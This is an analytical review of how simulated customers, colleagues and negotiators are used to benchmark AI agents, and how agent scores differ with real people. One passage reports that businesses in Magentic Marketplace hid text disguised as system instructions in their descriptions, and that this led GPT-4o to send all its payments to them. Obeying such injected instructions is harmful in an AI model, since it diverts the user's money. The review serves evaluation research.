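In one task, John Smith's phone has no service. The setup program has turned on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card, but the simulator's instructions mention only the symptom. When the agent asked for a connection check, the simulator called a function that returned the phone's status and reported that airplane mode was on. It turned airplane mode off at the agent's request, but there was still no signal. The agent then asked it to check and reseat the SIM card, and the signal returned. The simulator thanked the agent and sent the stop message, and the benchmark checked the phone's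 state to confirm that it was connected.

Barres and colleagues build such tasks by combining faults from 15 groups. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that fix it and a check on the final state. The combinations give 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program verifies that the complete fix solves each task and that the task remains unsolved until then.

The simulator error rate was 16% in 50 telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail. This is a clear improvement, though the telecom tasks also differ from the retail ones in other ways. The evidence on critical errors is weaker, because the number of conversations containing them fell only from six to three.

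Making a simulated customer more reliable doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. Real callers misread the screen, change the wrong setting or claim to have restarted a phone when they haven't. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice. Their main result is that success fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini when the agent had to guide the customer instead of operating the phone itself. The drop could be larger with customers who make more of these mistakes.

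### Why a helpful assistant makes a poor customer

The simulators in both benchmarks are language models trained as assistants. That training favours complete, well-organized and agreeable answers. Real customers often write as little as they can, omit details, insist on what they came for and leave once they have it. A prompt that tells the model to play a customer has to counteract its training, and often fails to do so.

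*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who asked because they didn't know the answer couldn't give it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in about 61% of 2,000 cases. In another test, the assistant can't answer a question and suggests a different topic. GPT-4o did not stick to its original request about 29% of the time.

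The table shows the study's six measures for two assistant models and UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on messages from real users. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role | 80 | 39 | 94 | – |
| Sticks to the original request | 89 | 71 | 95 | – |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did | 15 | 1 | 64 | – |
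| Variety of words in first messages | 66 | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Rated human by an AI-text detector | 0 | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Word overlap with the stated goal (lower is better) | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Naous and colleagues conclude in their discussion that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators, and their data support this. Their abstract goes further and claims that better assistants make worse simulators, but the results were mixed. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the three measures of wording and worse on the three measures of behaviour. The larger of two Llama assistants also did better on three of the six measures, twice by a negligible margin. The comparison covers only four assistant models, all now old, and treats the larger model in each pair as the better assistant. The results are a good reason not to choose a simulator by its ranking as an assistant, but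 they are weak evidence about how current models would do.

### Training on what users wrote

UserLM reverses the usual training of a chat model by predicting the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Naous and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336 conversations in English.
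2. GPT-4o summarised each conversation into a general goal without details. With no goal, a developer can't direct the simulator to a particular task. With every detail included, the simulator just repeats them.
3. They turned each conversation into a series of examples. In each one, the input is the goal and the conversation so far, and the correct output is what the user wrote next. In the last example, the correct output is a marker that ends the conversation.
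4. They trained Llama3-8b-Base, a model without assistant training, on about 90% of the conversations. Starting from the assistant version of the same model worked less well.

They measured the fit with perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ)]

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood that Montali and colleagues wanted for traffic but could not compute from rollouts. It is easy to compute for a language model, which assigns a probability to every token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On messages from people outside the training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 21.4 for the Llama assistant of the same size. On a separate collection of conversations, the figures were 7.4 and 36.3. UserLM is therefore fitted to recordings in the same sense as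 a learned traffic model.

The choice of simulator also changed how well an assistant appeared to perform. On coding and maths problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt these tasks, so it could be too low. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the GPT-4o user. It also added its own demands far more often, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but the study doesn't establish how often they do so on these tasks.

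Wu and colleagues object that imitation mostly teaches a model how people write. A model may learn that someone uses a lot of emojis and still get their opinion wrong. They therefore trained HumanLM to predict six things behind a reply: the person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. During training, HumanLM generates, for example, a prediction of the person's stance, and a second language model scores how well it fits what the person wrote. The second model scores HumanLM's whole replies in the same way. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

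HumanLM matched the content of real replies 16.3% better than the best alternative, on average across six datasets. The gain was smallest, at 4.3%, on conversations with AI assistants, the dataset closest to an agent test. HumanLM scored 6.1 out of 100 there, compared with 5.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.5 for UserLM. A language model scored the replies on much the same criterion that HumanLM was trained on, which puts UserLM at a disadvantage. Most of the other data are comments and reviews, so the results support using HumanLM to model people giving opinions more than customers trying to get something done.

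### Why most user simulators are never fitted to recordings

UserLM and HumanLM are exceptions. The developers of τ-bench repeatedly adjusted their simulated customers' instructions until each task had only one correct outcome, running each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4-turbo agent to find problems. They did not adjust the customers to resemble recorded ones, and they acknowledge that relying on one model's agent may have biased the tasks. A prompted simulator draws on the human writing in its language model's training data, but nobody has adjusted its behaviour as a customer to match real customers.

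Part of the reason is privacy. The owner of an automated car can publish its recordings as boxes on a map, without faces or names. A conversation is much harder to anonymize because the simulator has to learn from the wording, which may contain names, addresses and purchases. Removing identities also limits what a simulator can learn. Wu and colleagues couldn't build user profiles from WildChat because it lacks precise user identifiers, so a simulator trained on it can learn how people write in general but not how one person behaves across sessions.

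The public logs also come from the wrong setting for most agent tests. WildChat contains conversations with a general chatbot rather than, for example, calls from passengers trying to change a flight. It also supplied the training data for the learned user model in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), so simulators from different research groups may share its gaps. For business correspondence, Wu and colleagues used emails from Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Companies with customer-service departments hold far more suitable recordings but have good reasons not to publish them, because the recordings contain private details and commercial information.

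Access to those recordings would not solve everything, because a transcript doesn't show what the customer would have accepted instead. Yusuf Rossi's willingness to take a keyboard without a backlight would appear in a transcript only if the agent told him that the RGB model was out of stock. A traffic recording does contain the positions and speeds that a road-user model has to reproduce, but Kesting and Treiber had the same problem with their drivers in Stuttgart, who never showed what speed they would have chosen on an empty road.

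## Simulated colleagues, sellers and negotiators as test counterparts

A counterpart agent has its own aims, so unlike the simulated customers in τ-bench, it may have reason to withhold information or mislead. Counterparts also differ in skill, and a more skilled seller makes a bargaining test harder.

### How much the other side matters

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate prices with each other, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both sides receive the list price. The buyer also receives a budget and the seller the wholesale cost, and each is instructed to keep that figure secret. The buyer makes the first offer, and the two take turns for up to 30 rounds while GPT-4o extracts the offers and judges whether they have a deal.

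The table shows the average discount from the list price when DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger negotiators, faced itself and three weaker models. It covers 39 cases that ended in a deal in every pairing.

| Model facing DeepSeek-R1 | Discount when this model buys | Discount when this model sells |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | 6.11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.08% | 11.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.14% | 13.09% |
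| GPT-3.5 | 2.99% | 17.35% |

In a test of buyers, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 as the buyer lowers the discount by about 3 points, but making the same replacement as the seller raises it by about 11. The score therefore depends more on the counterpart than on the system under test. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, all nine buyers got discounts within 2.6 points of each other. Even the weakest buyer probably did better against GPT-3.5 than DeepSeek-R1 did against a copy of itself.

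A weak model playing the seller may accept low prices partly because it fails to follow its instructions. These forbid selling below the wholesale cost, but GPT-3.5 did so at a rate of 5.75%, compared with 0.50% for DeepSeek-R1. A buyer's agent that gets such a price has benefited from a fault in the simulation, but its developer could easily mistake the low price for a sign of bargaining skill.

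Some sellers also exploited weak buyers by asking early on how much they could spend. Many buyers told them, despite their instructions. The sellers then based their offers on that figure, and some buyers paid more than the list price. A simulated customer who only wants help would not expose this weakness in an agent.

### Colleagues in a software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in an imaginary software firm, where the agent works with the firm's files, code and chat system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all the colleagues. Each has a profile with a name, role, responsibilities and projects, and the agent can message them for information missing from the task description.

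In one task, the agent has to complete part of a US tax form and ask the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. The correct answers earn 5 points, and contacting Wong earns 3. The benchmark combines such points as follows:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent earned every point, otherwise 0)

An agent that filled in the form correctly without contacting Wong would score 0.5 × 5/8, or about 31%.

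These colleagues have jobs of their own, but their interests rarely conflict with the agent's. In one run, the agent asked a colleague named Alex whom to introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi and said which team she was on, but the agent never contacted her and considered the task finished. The mistake was clearly the agent's, but a real Alex might have been less helpful, replying the next day or writing only "try HR". In another run, the agent couldn't find the person it needed, so it gave another user that person's name, which a real employee would probably have complained about.

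Xu et al. examined all 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found only one faulty run, which they traced to an ambiguous role description. Reviewers found a much higher error rate among the simulated customers of τ²-bench, perhaps because most exchanges with colleagues are short. The result is good evidence that the simulated colleagues stay in their roles, but it doesn't show that they act like real colleagues. Xu et al. also had no human professionals attempt the tasks, so the best agent's completion rate of 30.3% can't be compared with a human rate on the same tasks.

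### Role-play with private goals

The software behind those colleagues came from *SOTOPIA*, an earlier project in which both sides have goals. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote its 90 social scenarios and 40 characters with GPT-4's help. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's private goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to get $90, so they can't both fully succeed.

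Characters who are strangers know nothing about each other, acquaintances know such things as each other's name and occupation, and friends, relatives and partners know everything except each other's secrets. The two characters alternate for up to 20 turns, in which they can speak, gesture, act or leave. A judge, usually GPT-4, then rates each character on seven scales: achieving the goal, believability, learning something new, keeping secrets, the relationship, social rules and material gain. GPT-4's ratings of models on the goal scale had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, but the agreement was weaker on the other scales.

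Four language models played the roles in every possible pairing. A weak partner tended to lower the other side's score here, whereas a weak seller raised the buyer's score in the price negotiations. When GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to work out whether they had a friend in common, Llama 2 repeatedly didn't answer the question, and both sides failed. A counterpart's incompetence can therefore raise an agent's score when one side's gain is the other's loss, and lower it when the two need each other.

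SOTOPIA also compared GPT-4 with people on 20 tasks, pairing each person with either GPT-4 or another person without telling them which. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 out of 10 on its goals when it faced people, and the people facing it averaged 5.95. The researchers had selected these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4, so the human lead is probably smaller on ordinary ones.

The more useful comparison for judging counterparts is between people who faced GPT-4 and people who faced other people. Those who faced other people averaged 6.15, only 0.2 points more than those who faced GPT-4. With 40 conversations in one group and 20 in the other, a moderate bias is still possible, but there is no sign of a large one. However, this result applies to people, who may adjust to an odd partner more easily than an AI agent would.

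GPT-4 and people also behaved differently despite their similar scores. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. When its private target was to buy something for $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering that exact amount, so any further bargaining took the price above its target. A person with the same target opened at $400. A seller's agent tested only against GPT-4 would therefore face an easier negotiation than it would with these people.

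### A market of buyers and businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a whole market rather than a pair of agents, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A language model represents each customer, and its counterparts are language models representing restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent has access to what the customer wants and what those items cost on average. A business's agent has access to its own menu, prices and amenities, but not to the customer's budget or preferences. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one.

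The score for a purchase is the customer's benefit in dollars:

benefit = value × fit − price

Bansal and colleagues calculate a simulated customer's benefit from a purchase as its value minus the price paid. The value is twice the average price of the wanted items if the business provides every item and amenity the customer asked for, and zero otherwise. For example, if a meal costs $11 on average, buying it for $10 at a restaurant with the requested live music gives a benefit of $12 ($22 − $10). Buying it for $9 at a restaurant without live music gives a loss of $9. The researchers add up these benefits and compare the total with the best possible total and with the results of simple rules, such as always choosing the cheapest matching menu. No people take part, and the researchers leave mixed markets of people and agents to future work.

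The timing of the counterparts' replies mattered a great deal, because customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. If the competing businesses were identical, as they were in a related test of search order, customers lost nothing by taking the first offer. But customers can lose out when the first reply comes from a poor match. When agents received 100 search results instead of 3, total benefit fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early offers from unsuitable businesses were part of the cause. The speed of a simulated business's replies could therefore change an agent's score, although few developers would think of it as part of the counterpart's behaviour.

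Bansal and colleagues also made some of the businesses dishonest, with descriptions that contained invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the disguised instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. A test with only honest businesses would not have shown this difference.

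### People in the same negotiations

Newer studies have given people and language models the same bargaining problems. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller could accept $225,000 or more, and the midpoint between the two sides' limits was $230,000. People opened close to the midpoint and settled there. Every language model opened at $225,000 as the buyer. *LLM Rationalis?* treats this as a failure to assert value, which is debatable because the seller could not accept less. The models' behaviour as sellers is harder to defend, because several revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

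The models differed from people in both directions. On an index of how firmly a negotiator resists concessions, people scored 0.64 to 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, but GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. Choosing a different model could therefore change a counterpart from one that barely resists concessions to one that resists them slightly more than people do.

Language models can reach similar negotiation results to people while bargaining differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and a statistical negotiator in the same trading game. Groups of people and groups of models created similar total gains. But the models made cautious offers and accepted most of what they received, whereas people asked for more and were refused more often, according to the review *Personality engineering with AI agents*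 (2026). A model playing the counterpart may therefore accept an agent's greedy offer that a person would have refused. The review also describes supply-chain experiments in which language models generally bargained like people, so how closely they resemble people probably depends on the game.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, that their models correctly worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get a better deal, and that the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. An agent might therefore score well against such counterparts just by opening with an extreme demand, which may not work as well with an experienced buyer.

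A counterpart can also give one system an advantage over another, which may reverse their ranking. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series, and the effect was strongest for Google's Gemini models. Similarly, the self-play planner almost never crashed among copies of itself but often did among other cars. In TheAgentCompany, Claude plays every colleague, and Claude models were also among the agents tested. This may have given them an advantage, but the benchmark's results don't show whether it did.

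### Which counterparts have recordings

Drivers also have their own aims, but their interests can conflict only so far because they share the road and its rules, and a crash hurts both sides. When two people haggle over a price, every dollar one gains comes from the other, and bluffing is normal, so a transcript rarely shows the lowest price the seller would have taken.

Of the roles in this section, negotiating over goods has the closest equivalent to traffic recordings. Lewis and colleagues in 2017 and He and colleagues in 2018 published collections of negotiation dialogues between people. The participants were recruited and assigned goals, so the data are not naturalistic, but the assigned goals have the advantage of showing what each side wanted. SOTOPIA gave GPT-4 samples from these and other collections as inspiration for scenarios, but did not fit the characters' behaviour to those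 data.

Recordings of colleagues are scarcer. The Enron emails predate workplace chat, and Xu and colleagues note that administrative and financial data are usually private. There can be hardly any recordings yet of people bargaining on behalf of a business with a customer's AI agent, because the situation is so new.

### Human or AI counterparts

A simulated counterpart should behave like whoever the agent will deal with in use, whether that is a person or another AI agent. An agent that will bargain with private sellers by email needs a test against counterparts who resemble people. If it will mostly deal with companies' AI agents, the counterparts should resemble those agents, including their odd habits. For example, a simulated AI shopper should accept the first offer if real AI shoppers do, even though this would be an error in a simulated human shopper if real people compare offers.

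The second target is easier in one respect, because a developer can use the same model that the agent will meet. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes such a market, which the company ran with real goods in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then Claude agents bargained for them without consulting them. The company ran four versions in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus versions.

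When Opus was the seller, Haiku buyers paid an average of $24.18 and Opus buyers paid $18.63. Part of this $5.55 gap may be due to differences in the items they bought. Among items that sold in at least two versions, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item, which is less than half the gap but still sizeable in a market where the median price was $12.

An agent's expected result therefore depends on which counterparts it will meet and how often:

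expected result = Σ (share of encounters with counterpart j) × (average result against j)

Taken at face value, the raw prices imply that an Opus seller would average about $21.40 per sale if half its buyers used Haiku and half used Opus, and $19.74 if 80% used Opus. These shares will change as companies adopt new models, so an average over today's counterparts may soon be out of date. Separate results for each counterpart stay useful longer because a developer can reweight them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models against a fixed set of four automated negotiators, which at least gave every model the same opponents.

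Some researchers compare agents with a mathematically rational negotiator. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of language models reached a deal more than 98% of the time, but they took about three rounds and kept only about two-thirds of the possible value after losses from delay. The rational negotiators took 1 to 1.5 rounds on average and kept 93% to 100%. This comparison shows how much value the models lost, but a rational negotiator is a poor stand-in for a colleague, a shopkeeper or the language models in the study.

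Even a developer who tests against the right model usually won't know what instructions another company has given its agent. In Project Deal, though, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether its items sold or on what it paid, and its higher selling prices mostly reflected higher asking prices. But the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive. A sales agent that a retailer has tuned on thousands of negotiations could be much harder to bargain with.

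## Agent success rates with simulated users and with real people

Researchers have tested the same customer-service agent on the same tasks with simulated people and with real ones, a comparison still missing for driving systems. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, January 2026) makes this comparison using GPT-4o as the agent and retail tasks from τ-bench.

### Eighteen tasks and about 340 people

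τ-bench doesn't label its tasks by difficulty, so the researchers first ran the retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. Each task then had a success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and they chose three tasks from each of these six levels. In one task that the agent never solved, the customer wants to swap a 500 ml water bottle for the 1,000 ml one in another order. In one that it always solved, the customer wants the cheapest available desk lamp and asks how much money he will get back. A variant of Yusuf Rossi's keyboard and thermostat exchange is at the 80% level.

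The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers divided the US participants into six groups by age and by whether they mostly used Standard American English (SAE) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants from the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34 and formed one group per country. Most groups had about 40 people, but the researchers found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. Each person attempted four tasks in a chat window, two from the lower three levels and two from the upper three. τ-bench's usual program scored the results.

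People and simulated customers worked from the same adapted instructions. Seshadri and colleagues replaced the names with codes, removed personality cues such as "detail-oriented", and added an email address for the customer to give at the start of the conversation. They told participants to behave naturally but not to make up information.

The human participants were therefore also playing a role. They didn't own the keyboard and lost nothing by forgetting the thermostat, whereas a real customer remembers what he wants but may not have the order number to hand. Agent success rates with these participants are a much better reference than success rates with another language model, but they may still differ from those with actual customers, and it is hard to say in which direction.

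### Changing the model that plays the customer

Before testing with people, the researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent and had four language models play the customer on all 115 retail tasks, with three runs each.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
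| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

Every row uses the same agent, which solved about ten more tasks when Sonnet 4.5 played the customer than when Sonnet 3.7 did. This 8.9-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, although it is also the largest of the six pairwise gaps among the four models. Similarly, in nuPlan-R, changing the traffic changed one planner's score by 13 points.

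Sonnet 4.5 may be better at following the customer's instructions, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks during training. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't easily separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer could add nine points to an agent's score by choosing a different simulated customer, which is as much as many developers hope to gain from a new agent.

The human participants attempted only the 18 selected tasks, so these results don't show which model is closest to people. On those tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% of the time with US participants, an average simulator bias of about +5 points.

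### The outcome calibration error

To keep errors in opposite directions from cancelling, the researchers compare success rates within each difficulty level and ignore the sign of the gap. The result is the *outcome calibration error*:

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users, respectively, at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The papers call this measure ECE (expected calibration error), after a similar formula for checking whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

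For US participants, the largest gaps were at the 0% and 60% levels. Participants and the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks that simulated customers had never solved, a gap of 30.8 points. They solved 39.0% of those at the 60% level, a gap of 21.0 points. The average of the two gaps is 25.9. Since each level had about a sixth of the conversations, the published totals also determine the average for the other four levels:

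| Difficulty level | Simulated users | US participants | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 |
| The other four, averaged | 60% | about 50% | about 10 |
| All six | 50% | 45.2% | 15.1 |

At the other four levels, the agent's success with US participants was about 10 points lower on average than with simulated users. The average gap ignoring sign was also about 10 points, so the simulation must have overstated success at nearly all of these levels. At the 0% level it could not overstate success, because no success rate is below zero.

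### Regression to the mean

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. But part of this pattern would appear even if the simulated users were perfect, because five runs give only a rough idea of how hard a task is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that tasks with identical true success rates can show different observed rates after a few attempts.

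An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing it five times in a row. Bad luck would then put the task in the 0% level, but the agent would still succeed about 30% of the time on further attempts, with the same simulator or with people. Similarly, some tasks reach the 100% level by good luck, and the agent will do worse on them next time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

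*Lost in Simulation* uses the same five runs to sort the tasks into levels and to supply the simulated success rates in the formula. The researchers didn't run the simulator again after sorting, and they don't discuss regression to the mean.

How much of the error could this explain? If tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, then a task that the agent solved in c of five runs has an expected true rate of:

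expected true rate = (c + 1) / 7

For tasks solved in none of the five runs, this gives 14%, compared with 30.8% with people, so regression could account for a little under half of the gap between 0% and 30.8%. For tasks solved in three of the five, it gives 57%, compared with 39.0% with people, so regression explains only 3 of the 21 points between 60% and 39.0%.

Across all six levels, the expected gap from regression alone averages about 9 points. The chance selection of three tasks for each level adds to this, so even a perfect simulator would have an error of roughly 11 points. A less even spread of true rates, fitted to τ-bench's published results for GPT-4o, lowers this to about 10. The US error of 15.1 should therefore be compared with 10 or 11 rather than zero, which makes it much less striking.

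The overstatement at the 60% level is the stronger half of the finding, but it is based on three tasks and is one of the two largest gaps among six levels. A single task with instructions that people tend to misread could account for much of it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which treats poor calibration of simulators as one of several layers of error in agent tests, calls miscalibration "a measured fact" based on this study. That claim is too strong for the pattern across difficulty levels.

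In a rerun, the researchers told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly and ran the 18 tasks five more times. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty depends on how the customer behaves. But if the tasks' true success rates were evenly spread, about 11 would change level on average even with the same prompt. If each task's true rate were exactly its observed rate, seven or eight would still move. Overall success fell from 50.0% (45 of 90 runs) to 46.7% (42 of 90). The rerun is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of politeness, though it is good evidence that five runs are too few to assign levels reliably.

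The remedy is to sort tasks with one set of runs and measure them with another. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) did this for SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without added skills. In cases where agents had done well without the skills, adding them seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points. On runs kept out of the selection, the loss was 0.5 points, which is compatible with no loss. In cases selected because the skills had seemed to hurt, the apparent loss fell from 56.2 points to 9.9. Regression to the mean explained much of that loss but not all of it, and the same may well be true of the calibration gap.

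More simulated runs would also have been cheap. When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, they put the cost of a retail conversation at $0.61, counting both the agent and the simulated customer. At that price, 50 new runs of each of the 18 tasks would cost about $550, probably far less than the study paid its participants.

### Dialect, age and country

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) argues that regression to the mean can't explain some of the changes in accuracy between language models. Accuracy tended to fall on questions that a model had mostly answered correctly and rise on those it had mostly answered wrongly, as regression predicts. But one model family got worse in physics and another in law, and regression would not produce losses specific to a subject.

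*Lost in Simulation* compares every group of participants with the same simulated baseline, so differences between groups come entirely from the human conversations.

| Participants | Success rate | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE speakers, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE speakers, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
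| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's success rate was 11.2 percentage points lower with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers (p < 0.001).

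On averages alone, the simulator looks almost perfect for SAE speakers, with 50.0% success in simulation and 50.6% with people. Their calibration error of 11.7 is also close to what a perfect simulator would get. For AAVE speakers, the simulation overstated success by more than 10 points on average, and the calibration error of 20.3 is well above what regression is likely to produce. The study's best evidence that simulated users mislead therefore concerns AAVE speakers. A company that relied on the simulated score would judge fairly accurately how well its agent serves SAE speakers but overestimate how well it serves AAVE speakers.

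The gap in success between the dialects widened with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 12 in the middle group and 19 among the oldest. Success rose slightly with age among SAE speakers and fell among AAVE speakers. The estimate for the oldest AAVE speakers is imprecise because it comes from only 22 people, or about 88 conversations, but the difference from SAE speakers of the same age was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

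It is less clear that dialect causes the difference. Seshadri and colleagues recruited Black participants who said they mostly used AAVE and White participants who said they mostly used SAE, so other differences between the groups could contribute. They don't report how much AAVE the participants typed in the chats. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong model, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with SAE speakers. Trouble understanding AAVE could explain this gap, but so could some participants describing the items less fully.

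Differences between countries were smaller, and none was statistically significant. But with about 160 conversations per country, the study could easily miss a true difference of five or even ten points. Groups with fewer conversations also tend to look somewhat worse calibrated than they are. Chance makes a group's success rate at each level too high or too low, and both tend to increase the calibration error because the formula ignores the sign.

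The researchers also tried to match the simulator to a country by giving the customer a local name and city, for example Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. After each change, they sorted the tasks into levels again using five runs, so much of the difference may be noise. The simulated conversations contained no obvious local expressions that would explain a real effect.

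### Why the conversations failed

Conversations lasted about 16 turns with simulated customers and about 15 with US participants. The simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases about twice as often (39.2% compared with 19.9%).

The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible.

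| Responsible for the failure | Failures with simulated users (of 45) | Failures with people (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 18 | 28 |
| Agent alone | 22 | 11 |
| User and agent together | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping users who leave something out or misunderstand a question. The numbers are rough because there were 45 conversations on each side, but the direction of the difference is fairly convincing.

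Two things complicate this result. First, simulated users caused 40% of the failures in simulation, far more than the 2% to 4% that Yao and colleagues found in airline tasks, so simulated customers also make mistakes in following instructions. Second, some human errors occur because participants are acting out a written role. If a participant overlooks the second half of an instruction, the program counts a failure, although someone who really wanted two items exchanged would probably have asked for both. Part of the difference between success rates with simulated users and with real people may therefore reflect how carefully participants read their instructions.

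### Newer agents and simulators

The gap remains with models newer than GPT-4o. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) uses 483 airline and retail conversations between people and a GPT-5.2 agent, taken from the 451-person study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. The agent succeeded in 61% of those conversations. When various simulators attempted the same tasks with the same agent, its success rate differed from the rate with people by 5 to 54 percentage points, depending on the simulator.

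Three of the methods prompt an ordinary language model. One uses the benchmark's standard instructions with no persona. RealUserSim adds a persona drawn from a real conversation. CUE, the researchers' own method, learns numerical descriptions of many recorded sessions, samples a new description and turns it into instructions. The table shows by how many points each method missed with each model that played the customer.

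| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| RealUserSim | 35 | 5 | 31 |
| CUE | 32 | 10 | 12 |

The choice of language model mattered about as much as the choice of method. Personas generally made the simulated customers write more like people, but with Llama both kinds of persona moved the agent's success rate further from its rate with real people. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make the wording more natural while also changing how cooperative the customer is or how hard the task becomes.

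The agent's success rate with UserLM-8b, the model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, was 39 points off its rate with real people. It must have been too low, because a rate 39 points too high would mean that the agent never failed. This casts some doubt on Naous and colleagues' view that the lower scores assistants get with UserLM-8b are more realistic, at least for customer-service tasks.

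A simulator can also match the human success rate even though its conversations fail for different reasons. RealUserSim with GPT-5.4 Mini came within 5 points of the human rate, the closest result of all, but its share of user-caused failures differed by 38 points from the share in the human conversations. If the developer fixes the agent's own faults, the two success rates may well diverge, because the failures had a different mix of causes.

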